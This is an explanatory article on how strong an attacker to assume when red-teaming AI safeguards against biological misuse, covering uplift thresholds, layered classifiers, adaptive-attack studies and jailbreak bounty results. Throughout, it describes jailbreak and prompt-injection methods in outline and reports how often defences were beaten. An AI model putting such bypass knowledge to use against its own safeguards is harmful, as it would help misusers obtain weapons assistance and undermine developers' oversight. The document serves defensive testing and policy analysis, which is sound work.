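# How strong an attacker to assume when testing AI safeguards against biological misuse

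## Jailbreak defences, biological uplift and the choice of attacker

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn a lot of biology from their training text. Most of that knowledge is useful to students, doctors and drug researchers, but some of it could also help a person make a biological weapon. The companies that offer the most capable models therefore add safeguards, which are measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or banning a customer's account. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should block. Developers look for jailbreaks by red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker and try to get past the safeguards.

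The result of a red-teaming exercise depends heavily on which attacker the red-teamers imitate. A defence that stops everyone who asks a forbidden question once may fail against someone who keeps trying for a month, and one that stops that person may still fail against a skilled team that studies how it works. Jailbreaks also differ in scope, from those that unlock a single answer to universal jailbreaks, which are reusable methods that work on most harmful requests in a domain. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has pointed out that the field has no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is, so two developers who each report "a jailbreak" may be reporting very different things.

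### What counts as uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools open to them. A model that only repeats a textbook gives no uplift, however alarming the text looks. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, reports that the Forum's members had by then converged on roughly one threshold. It is whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with other available resources. But the members used different baselines for that comparison. OpenAI measured against the tools available in 2021, Anthropic against the online resources of 2023, and Amazon and Meta against whatever was public at the time of the test. If other tools improve as fast as models do, a moving baseline can hide gains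 in what models can do that a fixed one would register. The members had also not defined "significant".

OpenAI calls its version of this threshold "High". A model reaches it if it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 defines the company's two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and then deploy known chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can substitute for the scarce human expertise that is now the main barrier to novel weapons of that kind. The test for CB-2 is whether a well-resourced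 team could use the model, from design to deployment, for work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

Anthropic revised the CB-2 wording in May 2026. The earlier wording, in its February 2026 Risk Report, concerned significant help to threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model can speed up a capable team considerably and still fall below the threshold. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 does this.

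The CB-1 threshold describes an amateur attacker and the CB-2 threshold a funded team, and the February report recommends a different standard of defence for each. For known weapons (CB-1), a developer should argue convincingly that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For novel weapons (CB-2), even well-resourced and well-staffed actors should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

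### One request, layer by layer

ChatGPT agent is a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes in detail what happens when a user asks the agent a detailed question about a dangerous pathogen.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all help with weaponisation and to keep its answers general on dual-use topics, where the same work can serve medicine or harm. At this stage the model has only the conversation to judge by, and an impostor can type the same words as a vaccine researcher. Training also doesn't remove the model's knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) describes refusal training as a change to surface behaviour that adversarial prompts can get round. OpenAI reports that the model unaided gave a safe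 response 87.9 per cent of the time on difficult prompts from red-teamers with PhDs relevant to biosafety, and 96.9 per cent of the time on a filtered, high-risk sample resembling real traffic, which leaves the remaining responses for the other layers to catch.

Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence. The first is fast and picks out biology content, which it passes to a slower reasoning model that decides whether the user may see the response. The pair covers the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. OpenAI tested the second stage on a deliberately hard set of examples, including jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. It caught 83.8 per cent of the content it should have flagged, and 64.7 per cent of its flags were correct. The other flags were false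 positives, meaning the content was harmless, and OpenAI accepted them in order to catch more harmful content.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a classifier fires on Fable 5 in Anthropic's own apps, the request goes to a less capable model instead. As a safety margin, the company also sets the classifiers to catch some requests that are very likely harmless, and at launch it blocked almost all biology requests. Because a classifier judges only the exchange in front of it, it can miss a pattern that emerges only across many exchanges or several accounts.

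Account monitoring provides some of that view. OpenAI uses automated systems and human reviewers to scan conversations. It bans users who seek help with a biological threat, tries to keep them from returning under new names and, in extreme cases, may notify the police. Monitoring can reveal repeated probing even when each request looked innocent, but a harmful answer may already have gone out by then. Reviewers also have to distinguish would-be attackers from biologists whose legitimate work covers similar topics. OpenAI tested the process on two days of red-team traffic. Every red-teamer active in that period was queued for human review, and staff banned the accounts. That is encouraging, though people who attack a biology filter all day are easy to spot. Anthropic gave less priority to a related measure, the slower analysis of traffic after the fact, because the results had not proved actionable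 enough.

A biologist whose legitimate questions are repeatedly blocked may apply for trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users looser safeguards than the public gets. Under the scheme that OpenAI planned in 2025, these users would receive detailed answers on dual-use topics, while the system would still block weaponisation. Vetting draws on facts that no classifier has, such as the applicant's institution, purpose and security arrangements, but it cannot guarantee who later uses the account. The routes to misuse listed in Anthropic's Risk Report include an attacker passing the vetting and an attacker stealing a trusted customer's credentials. One large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from Anthropic's classifiers.

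These defences protect only the traffic that passes through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of a later Risk Report, reports that Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 contractors generated about 133 million exchanges there. A contractor would not have needed a jailbreak, and no test of the classifiers, however severe, would have found the gap.

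### How the safety claim came to rest on safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe despite having them. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) describes a shift from the first argument to the second over a single summer. While the first argument holds, a jailbreak gains an attacker little, because the model provides roughly what a search engine would have. Once the developer concedes that the model might provide uplift, the case for safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

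Anthropic acted first, in May 2025, when it could no longer comfortably rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger protections. OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, the first launch it treated as "High" in biology. It wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the step precautionary. An OpenAI researcher quoted in Fortune (2025) said that releasing the model without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI then treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 in the same way. By the end of August, Google DeepMind and xAI had made similar concessions.

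Stein-Perlman was not convinced that all four had the defences to match. He found decent evidence from OpenAI and especially from Anthropic, almost no information from DeepMind, and dubious claims from xAI. He also considered theft of the weights (the numerical files that make up a model) a bigger problem than jailbreaks of hosted models, because whoever holds the weights can easily disable the safeguards.

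In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms: Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, for a small number of vetted partners, and Fable 5, with additional classifiers, for everyone else. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the version without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. On 7 August Anthropic stated that, by its own assessments, Fable 5 could provide "significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities that the actor could not find anywhere else. This was a much firmer concession than OpenAI's in 2025, when OpenAI acted because it could not rule out the danger. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share their weights, only the safeguards keep the public from using these capabilities. Anthropic released the successor,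 Fable 5.1, in September 2026 with the same biological safeguards.

How much uplift a model would give a real attacker remains uncertain. In one of Anthropic's trials, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63 per cent on the graders' rubric, against 25 per cent for a group with only the internet. The ratio of about 2.5 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and every participant made errors that would have made their plan fail. OpenAI tested a pre-release version of ChatGPT agent with its safeguards in place, to measure how much help still reached users. Novices answered quizzes about two biological agents with and without the model. They averaged 50.5 per cent with it and 44.7 without on one quiz, and 36.9 with it and 37.8 without on the other. The study was designed to detect only a large effect.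 Both companies' studies assessed only written work, and Anthropic acknowledges that experts disagree about how much practical laboratory skill matters.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what knowledge, access, time and money they have. Anyone who tests a safeguard assumes one, even if they don't write it down.

The *goal* comes first because it determines what counts as a successful attack. OpenAI planned for novices seeking known threats and for experts seeking to create or modify them. According to WDBO, Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 included real, though unnamed, actors who had tried to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. Both companies reason that a weapon takes so long to make that the attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, and Anthropic expects dozens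 of queries from a non-expert. Both therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks, because a bypass that yields one answer or works for an afternoon would not provide enough help for such a long project. Anthropic admits that this assumption could be wrong, since someone might extract a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone. In that case smaller jailbreaks would matter more, and the company says it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

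*Knowledge of the defence* can greatly change a test's result. OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, its internal policy text and access to its monitors' reasoning. Over four rounds of attack and repair, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven, and noted that this access had made the attacks easier to find than they would be for a malicious user.

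*Access* ranges from an ordinary account to stolen weights, with programming interfaces and trusted-access exemptions in between. Anthropic's Risk Report treats these as separate variants of the threat and considers the simplest the most likely, in which a person finds and uses a universal jailbreak that is already public.

A developer can partly control the *number of attempts* by banning accounts. It can also partly control *feedback*, which is what the attacker learns from a failure. Fable 5's apps tell users when another model has answered in its place. The Frontier Model Forum lists an experimental alternative in which the system quietly slows down or degrades its answers. An attacker would learn less from that, but it could badly mislead an honest researcher whom the system misjudged.

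*Time and money* are the easiest parts to count. FAR.AI, an outside testing group, spent 40 hours over two weeks on ChatGPT agent and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which overcame some of the layers of defence. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and has averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. Forty hours is much less than the weeks or months of probing that OpenAI expects from a real attacker. Testers compensate with skill, and sometimes with inside knowledge, but it is far from obvious how much testing time these can replace.

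### Determined is not the same as adaptive

Discussions of jailbreaks often conflate determined attackers with adaptive ones. A determined attacker keeps trying after refusals, over many attempts, accounts or days. An adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds and changes the attack accordingly.

A test can include persistence or adaptation without the other. One of OpenAI's automated evaluations inserts known jailbreaks into a set of harmful prompts. This test is static, meaning that the attacks are fixed in advance, so repeating it a thousand times would add persistence but no adaptation. An expert with a single free afternoon can adapt but has little time to persist. The UK institute's four rounds of testing included both, because the testers had to find new attacks as OpenAI fixed the old ones. The attacker Anthropic considers most likely, who borrows a public jailbreak and relies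 on it for months, is very persistent but doesn't need to adapt until the company blocks that jailbreak. A claim that a safeguard "withstood persistent attack" therefore means little unless readers know whether the attackers could change their method.

Three invented attackers show how the parts combine. The entries are illustrations, and real people will fall between the columns.

| | Person who asks once | Persistent amateur | Expert team with automated tools |
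|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | One harmful answer | Long-running help with a known weapon | Long-running help, perhaps with a novel weapon |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Whatever is public | Detailed, from deliberate study |
| Access | One ordinary account | A few ordinary accounts | Many accounts, a programming interface, perhaps stolen credentials |
| Attempts | One | Dozens or hundreds | Thousands, mostly by software |
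| Use of feedback | None | Notices refusals and tries again | Records and analyses each response |
| Time and money | Minutes, no budget | Weeks or months, small budget | Months, ample budget |
| Determined? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive? | No | Slightly | Yes |

Almost any safeguard in use will stop the person in the first column, and the dispute is over how far to the right a test should go. Some argue that testers should play a determined, adaptive attacker, because a safety claim needs a defence that survives one. Others want the simulated attacker to have the skill, patience and means of the people most likely to attempt misuse. A third group wants every developer to face the same fixed set of attacks, as a minimum standard that lets outsiders compare results. A fourth group assumes that some bypass will always exist, and relies on monitoring, quick response and controls outside the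 model to prevent harm.

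## The case for testing against a determined, adaptive attacker

The most demanding view of safeguard testing starts from the fact that a developer has to settle on its safeguards before releasing a model, while an attacker can study the released system before choosing a method. A static test reverses that order, because the developer can look at the attacks first and build something that stops them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) conclude that a defence should be tested against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to the defence's design and has no artificial limit on computing power.

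Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail, while showing that it is secure requires ruling out every possible attack. No number of failed attacks can prove that. But if skilled attackers fail even when they are free to change their approach, that is better evidence that the defence works than the failure of a list of old prompts, which the defence may have learned to recognise.

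A company that hosts its own model can respond to attacks by banning accounts and fixing the weaknesses attackers find, which it can no longer do once it has published the model's weights. This makes the second-mover argument weaker for hosted chatbots, but the argument still applies, because a fix can't take back an answer that somebody has already saved.

A long-standing principle in cryptography, stated by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, is that a cipher must stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By the same principle, a tester of AI safeguards should assume that the attacker knows which safeguards are running and how they work. Documents leak, staff change jobs, and a patient attacker can learn a good deal by noting which requests fail. The analogy is imperfect because a safety classifier has no equivalent of a key, a small secret that the developer can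 replace after a leak. In practice, developers keep some details secret as an extra precaution. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) left certain details of Anthropic's classifiers out of *Constitutional Classifiers* to protect the system, but they described its architecture to the people they paid to attack it.

Jailbreaks can also be reused. Finding a universal jailbreak takes skill, but using someone else's may take very little, so a developer that expects its typical misuser to be an amateur may still need a defence that stops experts. Besides the length of the project, Sharma and colleagues give two reasons why amateurs would want a universal jailbreak in particular. Amateurs can't check scientific claims themselves, so they need reliable answers, and they need specifics where an expert could manage with generalities. A universal jailbreak provides both, and in effect turns the model into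 one without safeguards.

The final argument is the size of the possible harm. A filter that lets through one insult in a thousand has done its job, and the company can study the failure afterwards. If a safeguard lets through information someone was missing to build a biological weapon, the company may not discover the failure until an epidemic has begun. People who hold this view therefore care about the worst case and give little weight to the average success rate.

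### What happened to image classifiers

Researchers had much the same argument earlier about programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an input, such as an image, altered so slightly that a person would see no difference, but the program now gets it wrong. Many teams proposed defences, and other teams broke them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods in 2017 and showed that adaptive attackers could evade all of them.

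A year later Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. Each was claimed to be highly robust against attackers who knew the system completely. Seven appeared strong because they shared a flaw. Standard attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a mathematical signal that indicates how a small change to the picture would affect the answer. The seven defences scrambled this signal without fixing the underlying weakness, so the standard attacks failed and the test results looked excellent. The researchers then designed attacks that could cope with the scrambling, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Under these attacks, the six labelled between 0 and 9 per cent of images correctly. One of the two defences without the flaw, which works by training the classifier on fresh attacks, labelled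 47 per cent correctly. That was the best result of the nine on standard colour photographs, but it still meant that more than half of the images were mislabelled.

The share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen of the recent conference defences they picked, cutting accuracy well below what the original papers had claimed. They used no new technology, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. Often the defence's inventors had borrowed an attack designed for an earlier defence and had not redesigned it for their own. Tramèr and colleagues contacted all the inventors before publishing, and in all but one case the inventors acknowledged that the attacks worked.

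Calling a test adaptive doesn't make it a good one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own analysis, and that no single method would have beaten all thirteen defences they studied. Defences have improved only modestly since then. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* finds that no current defence is robust in practice, provably guaranteed and able to scale to large models.

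The attackers in the image studies could read the classifier's weights and compute exactly how it would respond, whereas the user of a hosted chatbot sees only text. The studies are therefore better evidence about how tests mislead than about how easily an attacker could get past a chatbot's safeguards.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2020 study, thought that researchers had forgotten all this when they moved on to language models. They wrote that most teams either reused fixed collections of old attacks or ran generic automated attacks on small budgets. One of their examples of the first habit is xAI's model card for Grok 4. Nasr and colleagues came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, and the USENIX Security conference lists their paper in its 2026 programme.

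"The Attacker Moves Second" tested twelve defences, most of which address prompt injection. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the model reads for someone else, such as an email, and that person is the victim. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Only two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. Except for Data Sentinel's, the percentages below are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts or harmful goals on which an attack works.

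| Kind of defence | How it works | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Adds instructions that remind the model of its proper task or steer it away from harm | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: above 95%; RPO: 96% to 98% |
| Training | Teaches the model to resist sample attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tried; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Filtering | Puts a separate detector before or after the model | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: about 90% or more; PIGuard: 71% |
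| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't foresee | Data Sentinel: over 80% accuracy on the attacker's chosen task; MELON: 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. On a standard set of fixed attacks, MetaSecAlign had let through 2 per cent, and Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1 per cent. The two figures for MELON support Kerckhoffs's principle. Keeping the defence secret reduced the attacker's success rate on the model tested from 95 to 76 per cent, which helps but is far from enough to rely on.

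Nasr and colleagues used three families of automated attack and assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power. One family, an automated search, could query the system up to 800 times for each goal, but the median number of queries before a first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. When attacking filters, the search also received the detector's confidence score, which is more feedback than an ordinary user would get.

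People did even better than the automated search. More than 500 entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search managed 69 per cent. The best contestant who tried all 29 reached 75 per cent. A developer who used only automated attacks would have missed almost a third of these weaknesses.

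Most individual submissions in the contest failed, however. In the MELON challenge, 0.4 per cent of submissions against one version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, compared with 11.1 per cent without the defence. The lower figure can make the safeguard look stronger than it is, because it averages over newcomers, people who kept resubmitting hopeless attempts and a few experts. If an attack can be reused, the experts' results are the ones that matter. Averages can also understate a safeguard's strength. Contestants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash 23.8 per cent of the time with PromptGuard switched on and 9.3 per cent without it, which probably reflects differences in who took part and what they tried.

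The study is strong evidence that a near-zero success rate on fixed attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will fare against an attack designed for it. It is much weaker evidence about the layered systems, described earlier, that companies run around their most capable models. The twelve defences were mostly published research defences and small filters, although Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The researchers mostly tested them one at a time, without account bans or human reviewers. The two jailbreak defences faced a general set of harmful requests, and all the human testing concerned prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues see some value in filters, which are inexpensive to add and stop unsophisticated attackers.

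### Many tries at a small chance

Some of the appeal of this position comes from simple arithmetic. Suppose that each attempt to get past a safeguard succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, and the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

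1 − (1 − p)^n

If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of attempts, each try has a 1 per cent chance of success. The chance of at least one success is about 10 per cent after 10 tries, 63 per cent after 100, and 95 per cent after 300, a number that software can send in an afternoon. When the chance of success per try, p, is small, an attacker needs roughly 3/p tries to reach 95 per cent, so reducing p to a tenth of its value means the attacker needs ten times as many tries.

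The *International AI Safety Report* (2026) gives a success rate of around half within ten attempts for prompt injection. This figure does not measure the chance of extracting help with a weapon. If the ten attempts were independent, each would have had about a 7 per cent chance of success.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the danger. It understates the danger when the attacker learns, because p then rises from one attempt to the next. In Nasr and colleagues' tests against Data Sentinel, the automated attacker did badly at first, found a few partial successes midway and then improved very quickly. The formula also understates the danger if n counts only one person's attempts while hundreds of people are sharing what they find.

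However, many attempts fail for the same reason. Someone who sends minor variations of a bad idea learns little from the hundredth refusal, and some goals may be out of reach for a given attacker however often they try. The automated search shows how large this effect can be. Against PIGuard on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, successful searches needed a median of 82 queries. If every goal had been equally hard, with even odds of success by the 82nd query, the formula would predict success on more than 99 per cent of goals after 800 queries, but the search succeeded on only 49 per cent. Nasr and colleagues suspect that restarting the search several times would have achieved more of the goals, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

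Bans and repairs also lower the figure, because they cut n short or reduce p while the attacker is still working. A successful jailbreak may also be worth less than it seems, because it can make the model's answers less accurate. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran graduate-level science questions through two jailbreaks that had evaded Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 per cent correctly, but only 32.3 per cent under one jailbreak and 49 per cent under the other. An amateur who can't tell a good answer from a bad one would be poorly served by either, though the gap between the two suggests that attackers could find others that weaken the model less.

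A long project is harder for an attacker because it requires many answers. Sharma and colleagues model an attacker who has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten steps is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. Retrying each step would raise that figure, but every retry also gives the developer another chance to notice. A universal jailbreak removes this obstacle, because a method that works for one step will probably work for the others.

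### The developers' own contests

Anthropic has tested its classifiers against roughly this kind of attacker. For a first bounty, Sharma and colleagues chose 405 people from 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and keen newcomers. They estimate that 183 actively took part and spent a total of about 4,720 hours (plausible range 3,242 to 7,417) over two months. Participants had to find one method that would extract detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a full success and less for partial ones, and paid out $95,000 in all.

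None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards. When answers had to be about as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports. That is a good result against testers who knew the architecture, but the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so no company could sell it. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading system rather than beating the classifiers. One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a fault in the installation that let a little text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues reasonably didn't count this against the classifiers, but it would have been good enough for a real attacker.

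In February 2025 Anthropic opened a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web article with the same title as the paper, records 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody completed all eight questions in the first five days, but four contestants did in the last two, so a five-day challenge would have missed them. One of the four used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal, and another used one that it considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

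Anthropic says the contestants had an easier task than a real attacker in two ways. They could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by following the instructions. The company also left its classifiers unchanged throughout the contest, whereas in normal operation it would have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. These advantages don't invalidate the result, but they make 3,700 hours a poor estimate of the time a real attacker would need.

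The software developer Simon Willison objected to the target itself. He was disappointed that the contest asked for one universal jailbreak, since a method that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He has a point, and it matters most if an attacker needs help with only one or two difficult steps. Later tests went some way towards meeting it. Cunningham and colleagues also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which they define as attacks that answer more than five of eight questions with at least half of the unguarded model's detail. They compared four generations of classifier:

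| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | Four, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier, which reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | One, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty |
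| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which Anthropic built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked by automated search did far worse, with the median first success coming after 13 to 110 queries. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but a gap this wide suggests that production classifiers are much harder to beat than typical research defences.

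The ranking within the table is less certain, partly because the last row contains only one vulnerability, so chance has a large effect. If the production version had been as vulnerable as the previous generation, testers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, but they would still have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic also changed the questions and the payment scheme between some rounds.

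A footnote about the two-stage version supports the case for adaptive testing more strongly than anything in the table. Nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for that version, but expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A developer who had run only the bounty could honestly have reported that no universal jailbreak was known.

OpenAI runs similar contests and discloses less about them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several jailbreaks. The winning prompt had to work from a fresh conversation without setting off moderation. Testing began on 16 September 2025. By then, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), the company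 had already released the model, so the contest could improve its safeguards but not inform the decision to launch.

For the next round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize. It opened for applications in April 2026 and admitted only testers vetted by OpenAI. In July OpenAI (2026) made the contest a permanent private programme, extended it to GPT-5.6 and doubled the prize to $50,000. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, which in the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, findings and communications. It is sensible to withhold a working jailbreak, but under these terms OpenAI also decides whether outsiders learn how many people took part, how many hours they spent and whether anyone won, none of which would help an attacker.

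The same difficulty affects claims about newer models. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing offline tests and rigorous internal and external red-teaming. That may well be true, but readers can't infer a level of safety from this comparison without knowing how much effort it took to break either model.

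### If every defence falls in the end

An obvious objection is that no defence survives an attacker with unlimited time and money. Every safeguard would fail a test that assumed such an attacker, so the test would be useless for deciding which models to release or which safeguards to buy.

The objection has some force against Nasr and colleagues' version of the standard. They say they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a test can never prove that a defence is robust, and the best possible outcome is that capable people try as hard as they can to break it and fail. This is a sound rule for judging a research paper that claims to have solved the problem. But a company choosing between two imperfect safeguards needs to know which one takes an attacker more effort to break, and it can't learn that from a test that only marks both as broken.

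Developers can test against an adaptive attacker with a limited budget. Cryptographers already do this when they judge a cipher by whether breaking it would take more computing power than any real enemy could obtain. Nasr and colleagues accept that reasoning, but they don't extend it to a defence that can be broken with a day's work on ordinary rented hardware. A developer can state in advance how many testers it will use, what they know, and what tools, time and money they have. It can then report how much effort the first success took, or that the budget ran out first. This replaces the word "robust" with a claim that others can check and compare, such as "skilled testers who knew the design found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours". The UK AI Security Institute already reports some of its results as the number of hours its experts needed.

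Effort is hard to measure, and different measures can give different results. Anthropic's exchange classifier and its two-stage version had almost identical rates of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, yet testers needed less time on average to find one in the two-stage version. The hours needed depend on the testers' skill, while the number of queries depends on how much they automate, since software can make thousands of attempts in the time a person takes to write one good prompt. Reporting both measures, along with the money offered to testers, makes it harder to select only the most flattering figure.

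Any such figure is also only an upper limit on the effort required. If the quickest tester took 30 hours, a better one might take ten, and the best people for the task may not have been interested in a bounty. Results can depend heavily on who takes part, as the experts who broke the two-stage classifier showed. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by recruiting stronger testers, telling them more about the defence and giving them better tools.

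The second-mover argument still doesn't determine which budget a developer should choose. Forty hours, 1,700 hours and six months with a research team are each defensible against some attacker. To choose among them, a developer needs a view about who is likely to attempt biological misuse and what skills and resources those people could have.

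## The case for matching the tested attacker to the likely misuser

To choose a budget for its simulated attacker, a developer can start by asking who would gain from the model. The model adds little danger if its user could make a biological weapon without help, or would fail even with the best advice. The danger comes from the people in between, who would probably fail alone but could succeed with the model's help. Supporters of realistic testing want the developer to identify those people, give its testers similar skills, time and money, and judge the safeguard by whether it stops the testers. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, cite the US standards agency NIST for a similar principle, that an evaluation should mimic the conditions in which people are expected to use the model.

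Matching can make a test less or more demanding. A developer has little reason to pay a research team for six months of attacks if its model could help only amateurs. But matching also rules out a test in which the attacker asks once and gives up, because anyone who seriously wanted a weapon would keep trying.

### Four kinds of misuser

In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) distinguish lone actors, organised groups, insiders and states, and argue that developers should report uplift separately for different kinds of user.

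A lone actor usually lacks training, colleagues and a laboratory. A model can supply information and help with troubleshooting, but it can't do the laboratory work, and it is a poor substitute for the tacit knowledge that scientists acquire through practice. Chan and colleagues expect these gaps to remain the main obstacles for lone actors.

An organised group may have money, premises and a few members with scientific training, and lack only some of the expertise. By dividing the work and pooling skills and equipment, it can put the model's advice to practical use, which a lone actor often can't. Several biosecurity specialists interviewed for The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people and injured thousands with nerve gas on Tokyo trains in 1995. The same article describes University of Cambridge research on Boko Haram,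 the Nigerian jihadist group, whose members had used ChatGPT, Claude and several other chatbots for purposes including designing explosive devices. This is evidence that violent groups turn to chatbots for help with weapons, although it concerns explosives and not biology.

Insiders, such as employees of a laboratory, already have the training, the materials and a respectable reason to ask. They may lack someone they can consult without arousing suspicion, and a model could fill that role. Chan and colleagues warn that insiders can get past verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards in the model less effective. An insider whose employer has trusted access may not need a jailbreak at all.

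State programmes have specialists, laboratories and money, so a model mostly saves them time. Their staff may also have no hostile intent for a safeguard to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) cites Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive science, and they would have asked a chatbot their questions in good faith.

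### Why the least skilled may gain the most

People who favour matching often assume that the more skilled a misuser is, the less uplift a model provides. In June 2025 Fortune reported that OpenAI's worry was "novice uplift". If the assumption holds, safeguards are easier to test, because a defence that stops amateurs removes most of the added danger, and the experts who could beat it would gain little from the model.

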